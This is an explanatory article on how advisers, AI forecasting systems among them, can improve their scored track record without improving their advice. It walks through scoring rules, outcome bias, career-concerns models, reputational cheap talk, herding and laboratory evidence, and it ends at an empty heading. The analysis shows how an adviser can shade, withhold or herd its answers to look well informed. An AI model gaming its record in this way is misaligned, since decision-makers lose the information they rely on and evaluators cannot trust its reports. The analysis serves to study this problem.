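# Advisers who optimize their scored track record instead of the quality of decisions

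## What is an adviser's track record, and how can it differ from the quality of the advice?

An adviser's track record consists of their past answers, together with the outcomes that followed or the marks the answers received. Doctors, economists, weather services and investment analysts all have track records, as do AI systems that give forecasts or recommendations. People use these records to decide whom to consult and how far to believe them, which makes sense as long as a better record goes with better advice. A record can fail to reflect the quality of the advice, partly because it leaves things out, and partly because an adviser who knows what goes into it can improve the record without improving the advice.

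An adviser gives a forecast or a recommendation, a decision-maker acts on it, and an evaluator judges the adviser from what it said and what then happened. A minister who takes an official's advice and later decides on the official's promotion is both decision-maker and evaluator. In a bank, these roles may be separate, with a trading desk acting on an analyst's forecasts and a head of research deciding what the analyst earns. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018), a survey of the economics of expertise, uses the distinction between acting on advice and judging the adviser to sort its game-theoretic models. In some, the expert cares about the action that the listener takes, and in others about the listener's opinion of the expert.

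Track records are useful because the decision-maker usually cannot check the advice directly. A patient who is told that an operation carries an 8% risk of death cannot trace that number back to the evidence, but can ask how the surgeon's earlier estimates turned out.

### Marking a record

Suppose a consultant tells a manufacturer that four suppliers have an 80%, 60%, 30% and 90% chance of delivering on time. The first two deliver on time, and the third and fourth are late. Those four pairs of probability and outcome are the consultant's track record. The simplest way to score it is to count a forecast as right if it gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. The consultant then gets three out of four, or 75%.

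A count of this kind leaves out the consultant's confidence, which the Brier score includes. For each answer, the evaluator takes the stated probability, subtracts the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not) and squares the difference. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The four answers score 0.04, 0.16, 0.09 and 0.81, with a mean of 0.275. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than the consultant, who got three of the four right. Most of the consultant's score comes from the confident miss on the fourth supplier.

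The logarithmic score penalizes that miss more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the adviser gave to what happened. For the four suppliers, the scores are 0.22, 0.51, 0.36 and 2.30, with a mean of 0.85, compared with 0.69 for the person who always says 50%. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that, if the events are independent, the score ranks forecasters by the probability they gave to the whole set of outcomes. For the consultant, that is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.1, or about 3.4%. An adviser who gives zero probability to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, whereas the Brier score for the same mistake is 1.

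The public forecasting platform Good Judgment Open rates its forecasters with the Brier score, while another, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). An adviser's standing depends partly on which score someone else picked, because the choice can change who ranks higher. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) compared four services that forecast solar flares a day ahead. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193) but a worse logarithmic score (infinite against 0.587).

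Evaluators also look at calibration. An adviser is calibrated if the events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability it uses. For example, if fourteen of twenty events forecast at 70% happened, the match would be exact. The consultant's four answers are too few to test calibration because each gives a different probability.

Good calibration can go with useless advice. Glenn Brier of the U.S. Weather Bureau made the point when he introduced his score: Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, printed ten forecasts of rain for occasions of which three turned out wet. A forecaster who said 30% on all ten would have been perfectly calibrated, and would have given nobody a reason to carry an umbrella on one day and leave it at home on another. That forecaster's mean score would have been 0.21, while the actual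 forecasts, which did tell the days apart, earned about 0.095. (Brier's own formula also adds the error on "no rain", which doubles both figures.)

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Decision quality means how good a choice was given what people could know at the time, weighted by what was at stake. It differs from all of these marks.

Suppose an order gains the manufacturer 10 if the goods arrive on time and loses it 20 if they do not. At the first supplier's 80%, the expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, so ordering is a good decision. At the second supplier's 60%, it is −2, so a manufacturer who believed the consultant should not have ordered, even though the record counts the answer as correct. The fourth supplier looked best, with an expected gain of 7, but the order lost 20. The record would contain the same entry whether the advice was good or bad. If nine in ten suppliers of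 this type deliver on time and nothing set this one apart, ordering was a good decision that turned out badly. If the supplier's workers had already announced a strike, the consultant's 90% was indefensible.

Decision analysts regard the distinction between a decision's quality and its outcome as elementary. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) quotes Ward Edwards as saying that judging a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". Baron and Hershey tested whether other people follow this rule by giving 20 students short medical cases. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. The physician decided to operate. Students rated that decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to +3 (clearly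 correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the students knew the odds and had been told to judge only the thinking behind the decision. The average gap across all matched pairs of cases was 0.70 points.

The original experiment had a small sample, but Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated it with 692 online participants in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, and found that outcomes affected how participants judged the quality of decisions.

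Outcomes can still be evidence of the quality of advice. Baron and Hershey fixed the odds in their experiments so that the outcome would add no information. Outside the laboratory, an evaluator seldom knows what the adviser knew, so a bad result is a reason to suspect bad judgment. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are most useful when the people being evaluated have a motive to mislead others about what they knew. This is a problem for the evaluator, because an adviser with that motive is also the most likely to optimize its track record.

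### What a count of right answers leaves out

Luck tends to average out over a long record, but differences in stakes do not, because an ordinary record gives every answer the same weight however much depended on it. For example, suppose two advisers each advise on the same ten decisions, nine with 1 unit at stake and one with 100. Adviser A is right on the nine small ones and wrong on the large one. Adviser B is right on the large one and on six of the small ones. The scores in the last two rows are calculated as if both advisers assigned a 90% probability to every answer they gave.

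| | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 9 of 10 (90%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Units lost | 100 | 3 |
| Mean Brier score | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Mean logarithmic score | 0.33 | 0.76 |

An evaluator who promotes on the record picks A by any of the three measures, and a decision-maker who gets A's advice instead of B's loses an extra 97 units. A more refined score gives the same result as a crude count here because both treat all questions as equally important. Still, the loss of 100 does not prove that A is the worse adviser, since it came from one large decision and A may have been unlucky. An evaluator who weighted every answer by its stakes would rely almost entirely on that one decision. This is an argument for counting every answer equally, and it explains some of that method's appeal even though the method can go badly wrong.

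A nineteenth-century dispute over tornado forecasts shows how a track record can differ from the quality of the advice. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes how Sergeant J. P. Finley of the U.S. Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental tornado programme in 1884. Of his 2,803 forecasts, 96.6% were correct. Within two months, G. K. Gilbert replied that someone who never forecast a tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time. That person would have missed all 51 tornadoes that occurred, whereas Finley warned of 28 of them and raised 72 false alarms.

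Whether Finley's forecasts were better advice than permanent silence depends on the losses from each kind of error. Finley gave 72 false alarms but correctly warned of 28 tornadoes that silence would have missed. If correct warnings cause no loss, his forecasts were therefore better as long as a missed tornado causes more than about 2.6 times the loss of a false alarm. Few people in a tornado's path would put the ratio that low. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that the percentage of wrong answers measures a decision-maker's losses only when a false alarm and a missed event are equally harmful. They aren't equally harmful for the manufacturer either. With 10 to gain and 20 to lose, its threshold for ordering is a probability of 67%, while a simple count of right and wrong answers uses 50%.

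Taleb (2019) goes further in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*. He argues that skill at yes-or-no forecasts does not carry over to performance where gains and losses vary in size, and that under some distributions a good yes-or-no record is likely to indicate poor performance. The ten decisions above are a small example. The second claim applies where rare, very large events dominate the total, and it is no reason to distrust a record made up of many questions of similar weight.

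In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished between consistency (the forecast matches what the forecaster believes), quality (it matches what happens) and value (it helps the people who use it do better). Evaluators mostly measure quality, while decision-makers want value. If the adviser has stopped saying what it believes, decision-makers can't be sure of either.

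### Career concerns

Economists trace an adviser's motive for stopping to career concerns, the incentive to appear able because future work depends on others' opinions. Eugene Fama argued in 1980 that firms often don't need to tie managers' pay to results, because managers' concern for their reputations already disciplines them. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, built a model to see when that is true.

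In the model, a manager's results are the sum of talent, effort and luck. Employers see only the total, and they set next year's pay according to how talented they now think the manager is, so extra effort this year can look like talent. Employers understand this and subtract the effort they expect, so the manager's hard work doesn't mislead them. But if he eased off, he would look less talented than he is, so he has to keep up the effort. The pressure is greatest early in a career, when employers know little and each result changes their opinion more, and it fades as the record lengthens. Holmström found that Fama's conclusion holds only under narrow conditions. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”*, later corrected some mathematical errors in this part and found the results qualitatively the same.

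Encouraging effort is a fairly benign effect of reputation. Holmström's second model, in which a manager decides whether to propose an investment, is closer to an adviser's position. The firm cares how much it stands to gain or lose, but the manager considers only how the result will reflect on his talent.

In a numerical example, the firm believes there is a 50% chance that the manager is talented. A project will gain or lose 1 unit. An untalented manager succeeds half the time, and a talented one succeeds with a probability that only the manager sees, here 60%. The overall chance of success is therefore 55%, and the firm would gain 0.1 units on average. But the firm assumes that managers propose any project with a probability above 50%, so it expects a talented manager's proposals to succeed 75% of the time on average, and it judges the result by that standard. Success would raise its belief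 that the manager is talented to 60%, and failure would lower it to 33%. Given the 55% chance of success, the firm's belief after a proposal would average 48%. It stays at 50% if the manager proposes nothing, so he doesn't propose this project or any other that a talented manager would have less than a 75% chance of completing successfully. Once the firm accounts for this caution, the manager's threshold rises further, and in Holmström's model the only stable result is that nobody proposes anything.

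That extreme depends on the assumptions. Holmström notes that a manager who knows he is better than the firm believes may take risks to prove it. The manager in the example withholds a profitable proposal only because of how the firm will interpret the result, not because he is lazy or timid by nature.

Record-seeking means choosing what to say, or whether to speak, for its effect on the record rather than on the decision. Brier was already worried about forecasters "playing the system" in 1950, and remarked that working out how a forecast will affect the score is often easier than working out the weather. Under his scoring rule, forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they actually believe, but this protection has limits.

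Record-seeking takes several forms. An adviser can shade its answers, reporting something other than its honest view to look better informed. It can herd, repeating what other advisers say although its own information points elsewhere. It can take only the questions on which it expects to do well. And it can withhold an unpopular warning that it believes is correct, because speaking up would put its reputation at risk. This matters for AI advisers on strategy because a long record on important real-world questions would help people evaluate them, as Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) argues. But the correctness of a forecast about irreversible catastrophe is hard to measure, so a scheme that gives such an adviser larger decisions as its record grows would have to rely mostly on questions that are easier to score.

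## Why would an adviser who wants to look well informed not say what it knows?

Holmström's manager could protect his reputation by proposing nothing, because nobody would then learn how the project would have turned out. An adviser who has to answer a question can't do this, since the outcome will become known whatever it says. That may not be enough to make the adviser honest, although Keane and Runkle argued in 1998 that analysts' published numbers must be their real expectations because their livelihoods depend on accuracy (quoted in Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, 2022).

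The conclusion does not follow, as Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *Professional advice*, showed with a model of reputational cheap talk. "Cheap talk" means that the message costs nothing to send. It matters to the adviser only through what it suggests about the adviser's ability. The model has four steps:

1. The adviser receives a private signal, which is information that the evaluator lacks. Abler advisers get more reliable signals, but neither side knows how able this adviser is.
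2. The adviser sends a message, which may or may not match the signal.
3. The evaluator sees what actually happened, compares it with the message, and uses Bayes' rule to revise its opinion of the adviser's ability.
4. The adviser's payoff is that opinion. It does not care what anyone decides on the strength of its advice.

### A signal that goes against the odds

Suppose a retailer asks an adviser whether demand for a new product will be High or Low. High has a prior probability of 90%. Able advisers get a signal that is right 90% of the time, and weak advisers get one that is right 50% of the time. Half of advisers are able, so the signal is right 70% of the time on average.

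This adviser's signal is Low. Out of 1,000 such products, 900 will have High demand, and the signal will wrongly be Low for 270 of them. It will correctly be Low for 70 of the other 100. So the probability that demand is High is still 270/340, or 79%.

If the evaluator expects honest answers, a right answer raises the probability that the adviser is able from 0.5 to 0.643 (0.45/0.70), and a wrong answer lowers it to 0.167 (0.05/0.30). The adviser can work out what to expect from each answer:

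| After a Low signal | Reputation if demand is High (79%) | Reputation if demand is Low (21%) | Expected reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser says High | 0.643 | 0.167 | 0.545 |
| Adviser says Low | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.265 |

Saying High yields about twice the expected reputation, so the adviser hides its signal.

The 0.265 is also the adviser's own estimate of the chance that it is able. Weak advisers get a Low signal half the time and able ones only 18% of the time, so a surprising signal suggests that the adviser is weak. An adviser that answered honestly would reveal this evidence to the evaluator.

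Giving a probability would not solve the problem. "79% High" is an accurate forecast, but an evaluator who understood the situation would infer that the adviser had received a Low signal, because a High signal would have led to a forecast of 95%. The adviser's reputation would suffer just as if it had said Low.

Since reputation depends here only on being right or wrong, the adviser gives whichever answer is more likely to be right. Let *q* be the prior probability of High and *a* the average accuracy of advisers' signals. The adviser receives a correct Low signal with probability (1 − *q*)*a* and a misleading one with probability *q*(1 − *a*). The adviser reports a Low signal honestly only if the first probability is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to *q* ≤ *a*, where *a* is 0.7 here. *Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) derives this condition and the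 corresponding one for High signals, which requires *q* to be at least 0.3 in this example.

A more sceptical evaluator does not restore honesty. If the evaluator realizes that advisers say High whatever they have seen, it learns nothing from the answer, and the adviser's reputation stays at 0.5. This is still better for the adviser than the 0.265 it could expect if it said Low and the evaluator believed it. Outside the limits of 0.3 and 0.7, the only stable result is that answers carry no information.

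Even within the limits, honesty is only one stable result. At a prior of 60%, there is also one in which advisers with a Low signal report it two-thirds of the time, and one in which answers carry no information. Which one occurs depends on what the evaluator expects.

### What the decision-maker loses

The retailer would lose 100 on unsold stock if demand turned out to be Low. For 15, it can buy the right to return the stock. Without useful advice, the chance of Low demand is 10%, so the expected loss is 10 and the retailer shouldn't pay 15 to avoid it. After a Low signal, the expected loss rises to about 21, so the retailer should pay.

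An honest adviser would reduce the retailer's average cost from 10 to 8.1 per product. The retailer would pay 15 for each of the 34% of products with a Low signal, and lose 100 on each of the 3% where demand was Low despite a High signal. Similarly, the retailer would take any precaution costing between 10% and 21% of the loss if it knew about a Low signal, but not otherwise. Honest reports of High signals would also help, because a High signal reduces the chance of Low demand to 4.5%. The retailer could then skip precautions costing between 4.5% and 10% of the loss, which it would otherwise buy every time.

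The adviser's track record shows none of this. An adviser who always says High is right 90% of the time, while one who reports its signal is right 70%. Counting right answers therefore favours the adviser who never warns anyone, as it did with Finley's tornado forecasts.

The adviser doesn't gain on average either. If it were always honest, its expected reputation would be 0.62 after High signals and 0.265 after Low ones, averaging 0.5 across all signals. If it always says High, its reputation is 0.5 every time. Ottaviani and Sørensen conclude that nobody benefits on average from the lost information. An adviser that could commit to honesty before seeing its signal would lose nothing on average, but once it has seen a Low signal, it has a reason to hide that signal.

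### Direction without strength

Real advisers usually have evidence that varies in strength, rather than one of two signals. In *Professional advice*, the signal *s* and the state of the world *x* can each take any value from −1 to 1, and ability *t* runs from 0 to 1. Given *x* and *t*, the probability density of a signal is ½(1 + *stx*). When ability is 0, every signal is equally likely whatever the state. As ability rises, signals with the same sign as *x* become more likely, especially strong ones.

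In a version with only two possible states, High (+1) and Low (−1), each has a prior probability of 50%. Advisers' abilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average is 0.5. An adviser with a signal of 0.8 should believe that High has a 70% probability. If it says so and the evaluator believes it, the evaluator's estimate of its ability will rise from 0.5 to 0.548 if High occurs and fall to 0.389 if Low occurs. Weighted by their 70% and 30% probabilities, these estimates average 0.5, so the adviser expects to gain nothing.

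If the adviser instead claims a signal of about 0.42, which corresponds to a 60% probability, the estimate will rise to 0.529 or fall to 0.456, averaging 0.507. The gain is small, but the adviser gives up nothing to get it, because being wrong after a strong statement lowers the estimate more than being right raises it. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that full honesty cannot be sustained in their model. When the prior is fairly balanced, advisers want to shade their answers towards a moderate signal. When it leans far enough to one side, they all want to shade towards that side.

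An evaluator who knows that advisers understate their confidence will read "60%" as meaning something stronger. The adviser then has a reason to understate it further, and precise statements lose their meaning. Suppose advisers could still choose between "probably High" and "very probably High". An adviser on the borderline would prefer the milder message, and so would those just above it, so the border would keep moving up until nobody used the stronger message. In the model, at most two messages survive, and they convey which way the adviser's information points but not how strongly.

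In the example with equal priors, the adviser's true belief can be anywhere between 25% and 75%. The decision-maker can learn only whether it is above or below 50%, which justifies a belief of either 62.5% or 37.5%. A retailer who should act only above 70% would never have grounds to act, even when the adviser's belief was 74%.

If the prior is lopsided enough, the adviser's report no longer conveys even the direction of its signal. With an average ability of 0.5, this happens in the two-state example once the prior for High passes 50.7%. A better reputation widens the range of priors over which an adviser can speak credibly, but no adviser can do so once the prior is above two-thirds or below one-third. The limit in the retailer's case was higher, at 70%, because there were only two possible signals, so an adviser had to choose between the truth and its opposite and could not shade its answer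 slightly.

Some of these results are more general than others. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen show that full honesty fails for almost any continuous signal that reveals something about ability. The limit of two messages is less general, and they give an example with a different kind of signal in which three are possible. The limit still holds when the adviser also cares about the decision, as long as it cares enough about its reputation. Complete silence requires that no signal be strong enough to overturn a very confident prior and that advisers not know their own ability. When they do know it, the most able are confident enough to contradict the prior, and contradicting it makes them look able. This creates a temptation to exaggerate, which matters most when advisers compete or speak in turn.

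An adviser with a better reputation does not always give more informative advice. Ottaviani and Sørensen compare two advisers with average abilities of 0.50 and 0.49, at a prior of 50.5%. A High message from the weaker adviser justifies a slightly stronger belief than the same message from the stronger adviser, so for some decisions only the weaker adviser is useful. The difference is less than 0.02 percentage points, so the example shows that this can happen but gives no reason to prefer weak advisers.

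An adviser can also shade its advice by leaving things out. It might say "build the factory" when its real advice is "build it if the permit arrives by June and steel stays cheap". According to *Why do experts give simple advice?* (2022), conditions make advice more useful, but they also make the expert appear more confident, so the expert's reputation suffers more if the advice turns out to be wrong. An expert may therefore drop relevant conditions.

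### A test in the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, researchers seldom know an adviser's private information, so they cannot tell whether the adviser reported it. Meloso and colleagues solved this problem by using balls with a coloured shell and a core of the same or a different colour. The adviser saw the shell and had to predict the core's colour. Each ball came from one of two equally likely urns. In one urn the shell always matched the core, and in the other the two colours were unrelated. The shell was therefore right 75% of the time on average, and according to the theory, honest reporting is possible only up to a prior of 75%.

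The experiment used two priors. In some rounds 60% of the cores were blue, which made honesty possible but not guaranteed. In the others 80% were blue, and advisers should always have said blue. Before seeing the ball, advisers chose whether to report its shell truthfully or say blue regardless. The evaluator saw the report and the core, then estimated the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. Advisers earned more when that estimate was higher, and evaluators earned more when it was accurate. The 94 participants played 64 rounds in fixed roles, with new random pairings each round.

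Once participants had some experience with each prior, advisers chose the honest plan 49% of the time at the 60% prior and 37% of the time at the 80% prior. The difference was statistically significant and in the direction the theory predicts, but far smaller than a switch from honesty to silence. At the 80% prior, an adviser who had seen an orange shell could raise its expected rating by about 10 percentage points by saying blue, yet more than a third of plans were honest. At the 60% prior, honesty gave an expected rating about 2 points higher, but about half of plans were still dishonest.

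The advisers differed in ways the averages don't show. About 41% mostly hid orange shells at both priors, and 30% were mostly honest at both. Only 15% mostly switched from honesty to hiding as the prior rose. Meloso and colleagues suggest that the consistently honest group may dislike lying. The model does not include this motive, which evidently matters more to some human advisers than a better rating does.

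Evaluators judged advisers less accurately than the theory assumes. At the 80% prior, advisers were less honest, so a wrong "blue" was weaker evidence about the quality of their information. An evaluator who knew how advisers were behaving would have put the chance of the informative urn at 44% after a wrong "blue", but evaluators' average estimate was 30%. They punished errors more heavily at the prior where errors were less informative, although this also made hiding somewhat less profitable.

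In further sessions, 47 new participants advised a computer that believed every report. At the 60% prior, about two-thirds of their plans were honest, 17 percentage points more than with human evaluators. At the 80% prior, the share of honest plans was not noticeably different from the share with human evaluators. Another 48 people advised a computer that learned from experience how honest advisers were, and they behaved much as advisers had with human evaluators.

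Trust matters because an evaluator who suspects that "blue" may conceal an orange shell will lower its opinion of the adviser less when "blue" turns out to be wrong, which makes hiding safer. At the 60% prior, the adviser does better by being honest only if the evaluator thinks the probability that it is honest is above 4/7, or about 57%. An evaluator's suspicion can therefore lead the adviser to hide what it knows.

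### Whether a long career restores honesty

Advisers usually answer many questions, so an adviser who hides what it knows may hurt its reputation later. *Will truth out?* (Klein and Mylovanov, 2017) argues that earlier models missed this because they covered only short careers. It finds that the incentive to hide information disappears if the adviser is patient enough, the career is long enough given that patience, and competent advisers are accurate enough given both.

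A variation on the retailer's case shows how a long career can encourage honesty. Suppose that able advisers are never wrong, that the retailer dismisses an adviser at the first wrong answer, and that the adviser wants only to keep the job. The prior probability of High is still 90%, but its probability after a Low signal is now 75%.

If the adviser says High despite a Low signal and is right, it keeps the job but learns that it is weak, because an able adviser's signal would have been correct. Its best strategy from then on is to say High every time, which keeps it in the job for ten more rounds on average. Hiding the signal is therefore worth about 7.5 rounds. If it says Low, it will probably lose the job at once, but there is a one-in-six chance that it is able, in which case it will never be wrong and can stay until the end. Once more than about 45 rounds remain, that chance is worth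 more than hiding the signal.

The calculation depends on able advisers almost never being wrong. If they are wrong just 3% of the time, an honest able adviser lasts about 33 rounds on average. Saying Low is then worth about 5.3 rounds, compared with 7.6 for hiding the signal, and a longer career does not help.

*Little White Lies* (Mylovanov and Klein, 2011), an earlier version of the research, supports the same conclusion, although dismissal after one mistake is a harsh rule for advisers who sometimes err and a more forgiving retailer might get better results. The paper found that if even competent experts occasionally make mistakes, the problem becomes more severe and does not vanish as the career lengthens. For a given error rate, adding more rounds may therefore not be enough, which is why the 2017 result ties the required accuracy to the length of the career.

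Fallibility matters most for rare events. In the original example, where able advisers are right 90% of the time, suppose the evaluator has become certain that the adviser is able. After a Low signal, High and Low are equally likely. If the prior for High were 95%, the same adviser would still put the chance of High at 68% after a Low signal, so High would be the answer more likely to be right. But the retailer would still want to know that the chance of Low demand had risen from 5% to 32%.

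The number of rounds is another difficulty. A weather forecaster can make 45 forecasts and see the results within two months. Someone who advises on wars or financial crises may not see that many comparable outcomes in a whole career, and an adviser who expects to change jobs soon has little reason to wait for them. *Should the Flatterers be Avoided?* (Klein and Mylovanov, 2011) finds that when careers are too short to restore full honesty, the best arrangement includes a grace period during which the expert privately learns its own ability. That result again assumes that competent experts never make mistakes.

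Klein and Mylovanov's expert also wants only to stay employed. In *Too good to be truthful*, Schottmüller (2019) studies repeated advice from an adviser who knows its own competence and whose preferences differ somewhat from the decision-maker's. As the adviser's reputation improves, it is less likely to be dismissed for incompetence, so it can push its own agenda with less risk. In that model, decision-makers sometimes dismiss even very competent advisers.

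## When do advisers follow the consensus, and when do they exaggerate their differences?

The retailer's adviser answered without hearing anyone else, but most advisers know what others have already said. A bank's economist reads other banks' forecasts, and a fund manager can see which shares competitors have been buying. Those earlier opinions affect both what an adviser should believe and how its own answer will look. The adviser may herd, moving closer to the consensus than its information justifies, or anti-herd, moving further away than its information justifies.

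### Safety in shared mistakes

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how managers who care about their reputations can rationally copy each other's investments and ignore their own information. In their model, able managers tend to receive the same information, while weak managers receive noise. A manager who disagrees with a colleague therefore looks less able. If both make the same mistake, an evaluator can attribute it to evidence that would have misled any able manager.

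Suppose High and Low demand are equally likely, and able and weak advisers' signals are right 90% and 50% of the time, as in the retailer's case. One adviser has honestly said High, and the second has a Low signal. The two signals cancel out, so the second adviser thinks either outcome is equally likely. Its reputation, which starts at 0.5, will depend on its answer, the outcome and whether able advisers make the same mistakes:

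| Second adviser's answer | Able advisers err independently | Able advisers always get the same signal |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees, and both are right | 0.643 | 0.659 |
| Agrees, and both are wrong | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Disagrees, and is right | 0.643 | 0.600 |
| Disagrees, and is wrong | 0.167 | 0.067 |
| Expected reputation from agreeing | 0.405 | 0.496 |
| Expected reputation from disagreeing | 0.405 | 0.333 |

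If able advisers err independently, the second adviser gains nothing by hiding its signal. If able advisers always get the same signal, agreeing is clearly better, mainly because being wrong together does much less damage than being wrong alone. In 2001 Jean-Claude Trichet, then governor of the Banque de France, complained that some market operators thought it "better to be wrong along with everybody else" (quoted in Dasgupta, Prat and Verardo, 2011, *The Price Impact of Institutional Herding*).

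### Herding without shared errors

Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required able managers' errors to be at least partly correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment* (2000), showed that this apparent requirement came from another assumption. The original model assumed that able and weak managers were equally likely to receive a good signal, so the signal alone revealed nothing about ability. When signals are equally reliable in both directions, this assumption holds only if the prior is exactly 50%.

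The tie in the table depends on that coincidence. If the prior for High were 51%, the second adviser would still think High slightly more likely after seeing a Low signal. Its expected reputation would be 0.410 if it said High and 0.400 if it said Low, so it would say High even though advisers err independently. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found herding at a prior of exactly 50% when some advisers receive an uninformative signal. Correlated errors strengthen herding, but herding doesn't generally depend on them.

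A longer sequence of advisers produces a herd even with the 50% prior and two signals. Suppose the first two advisers both receive High signals and report them honestly. Each signal is right 70% of the time on average, so each multiplies the odds of High by 0.7/0.3. After both reports, the odds of High are 49 to 9, a probability of 0.845.

The third adviser gets a Low signal, which cancels one of the earlier signals and leaves a 0.70 probability that demand is High. If the evaluator expects honesty, the adviser's expected reputation is 0.50 if it says High and 0.31 if it says Low, so it says High.

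An evaluator who understands this learns nothing from the third answer, so the probability stays at 84.5% and every later adviser faces the same choice. Someone who hears ten advisers say High and takes them for ten honest, independent opinions would put the probability at 99.98%. The evidence justifies only 84.5%, and in the other 15.5% of cases all ten are wrong. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that a herd is certain to form in a long enough sequence of such advisers, whatever the prior. Counting how many advisers agree is also misleading when they draw on the same material, as language models trained on similar data may do.

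### How an informational cascade differs

People who don't care about their reputations also copy each other, in what economists call an informational cascade. Abhijit Banerjee, and separately Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch, described it in 1992. Investors in a cascade use their own money and care only about the result. If two have already bought, a third with a Low signal still thinks there is a 70% chance of success, so buying is the right decision if the possible gain and loss are equal. Later investors see the purchase but can't tell what signal the buyer had.

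The third investor and the third adviser do the same thing for different reasons. If asked for a probability, the investor would have no reason to hide that hers was 70%, even though this would reveal her Low signal, since with a High signal she would have said 93%. The adviser wants to hide the Low signal because it suggests that the adviser is weak.

An honest report from the third adviser can help a decision-maker whose possible gain and loss differ in size. Suppose an order gains 10 if demand is High and loses 40 if it is Low, so the decision-maker should order only if the probability of High is above 80%. After two honest High reports, that probability is 84.5%. If the third adviser always says High, the decision-maker always orders, for an expected gain of 2.24. If the third adviser is honest, a Low signal still leaves High more likely but lowers its probability below 80%, so the decision-maker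 cancels the order. Being able to cancel raises the expected gain to 4.05.

Concern for reputation can hide less information than concern for profit. Suppose an investment has equal chances of gaining 20 or losing 10. One investor has bought, and a second has a Low signal. The second still thinks the chance of success is 50%, so her expected gain is 5 and she buys, which conceals her signal. An adviser in the same position who cared only about reputation, and whose errors were independent, would do equally well by reporting the Low signal. Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that hiring someone indifferent to the profit may therefore help later decision-makers learn more.

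Dasgupta and colleagues modeled trade between fund managers and people who use their own money. In their model, a fund manager who has seen colleagues buy an asset is willing to pay more than it is worth on average, because buying makes the manager look well informed. A manager with bad news about the asset prefers not to trade, since selling would suggest poor information. Traders who use their own money do not join the buying. After a run of purchases by fund managers, prices keep rising for a while and then fall back. This matches earlier studies of real markets, which often found that herding by institutions predicts higher returns in the short term and lower returns over longer periods.

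### When proof is not enough

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if advisers err independently and sometimes receive conclusive evidence, a mistaken consensus eventually collapses, because someone will have proof that it is wrong. They also give an example in which shared signals prevent the collapse.

In a numerical version, able advisers receive proof 30% of the time, weak advisers receive it 20% of the time, and both otherwise receive weaker evidence. Two able advisers always receive the same signal, and the evaluator initially thinks each adviser is equally likely to be able or weak. The first adviser says High. The second has proof that demand will be Low, and the evaluator expects the second adviser to disagree only if it has such proof.

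The second adviser's reputation will fall to 0.444 if it tells the truth and rise to 0.512 if it says High, even though the outcome will show that the truthful report was right and High was wrong. Two able advisers would have had the same evidence, so contradicting the first adviser proves that at least one of them is weak. If they agree, both could still be able and have received the same misleading signal. The temptation to lie is greatest when the first adviser has a good reputation and when able advisers are not much more likely than weak ones to obtain proof.

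The example is extreme because real experts never have identical information. Still, an adviser can have a reason to repeat a claim it knows is false, even if everyone will soon find out that it's false. So a decision-maker who relies on advisers to correct one another might get no correction.

### Why an adviser might exaggerate

The advisers discussed so far do not know their own ability. An adviser that knows it is able can gain by contradicting the consensus, just as it can by contradicting a confident prior.

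Suppose High had a 50% prior probability and the first adviser has said High. The second adviser has some private information about its own ability, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that it is able. According to Ottaviani and Sørensen's formulas, dissent can be credible only when the second adviser puts its own chance of being able at 60% or more if advisers err independently, or 67% or more if able advisers always share a signal. Below those levels, everyone repeats the first answer.

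Above them, dissent becomes a sign of ability, which gives less able advisers a reason to imitate it. Some contradict the first adviser even though their own evidence is too weak to justify it. This is inefficient, but so is the outcome where everyone agrees, because advisers then use too little of their own information.

*Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers* (Chevalier and Ellison, 1999) summarizes a related argument by Prendergast and Stole (1996). In their model, managers know how precise their information is, but evaluators do not. A bold decision suggests precise information, so young managers act more boldly than they should. Older managers instead change their decisions too little from one period to the next, because consistency also looks like ability.

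Jeffrey Zwiebel's 1995 model, which Chevalier and Ellison also summarize, explains both behaviours by the risk of dismissal. An unconventional choice makes the evaluator's eventual opinion of a manager more variable. An average manager would rather avoid that risk, because a bad result could lead to dismissal. Managers with very high or very low ability may prefer the unconventional choice.

Advisers who know their own ability don't always dissent. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that managers will still follow a strong enough consensus if being right helps their reputation more than appearing to know their own ability. The models are therefore consistent with either behaviour, and evidence from working forecasters and managers is needed to show which is more common.

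### Evidence from fund managers and analysts

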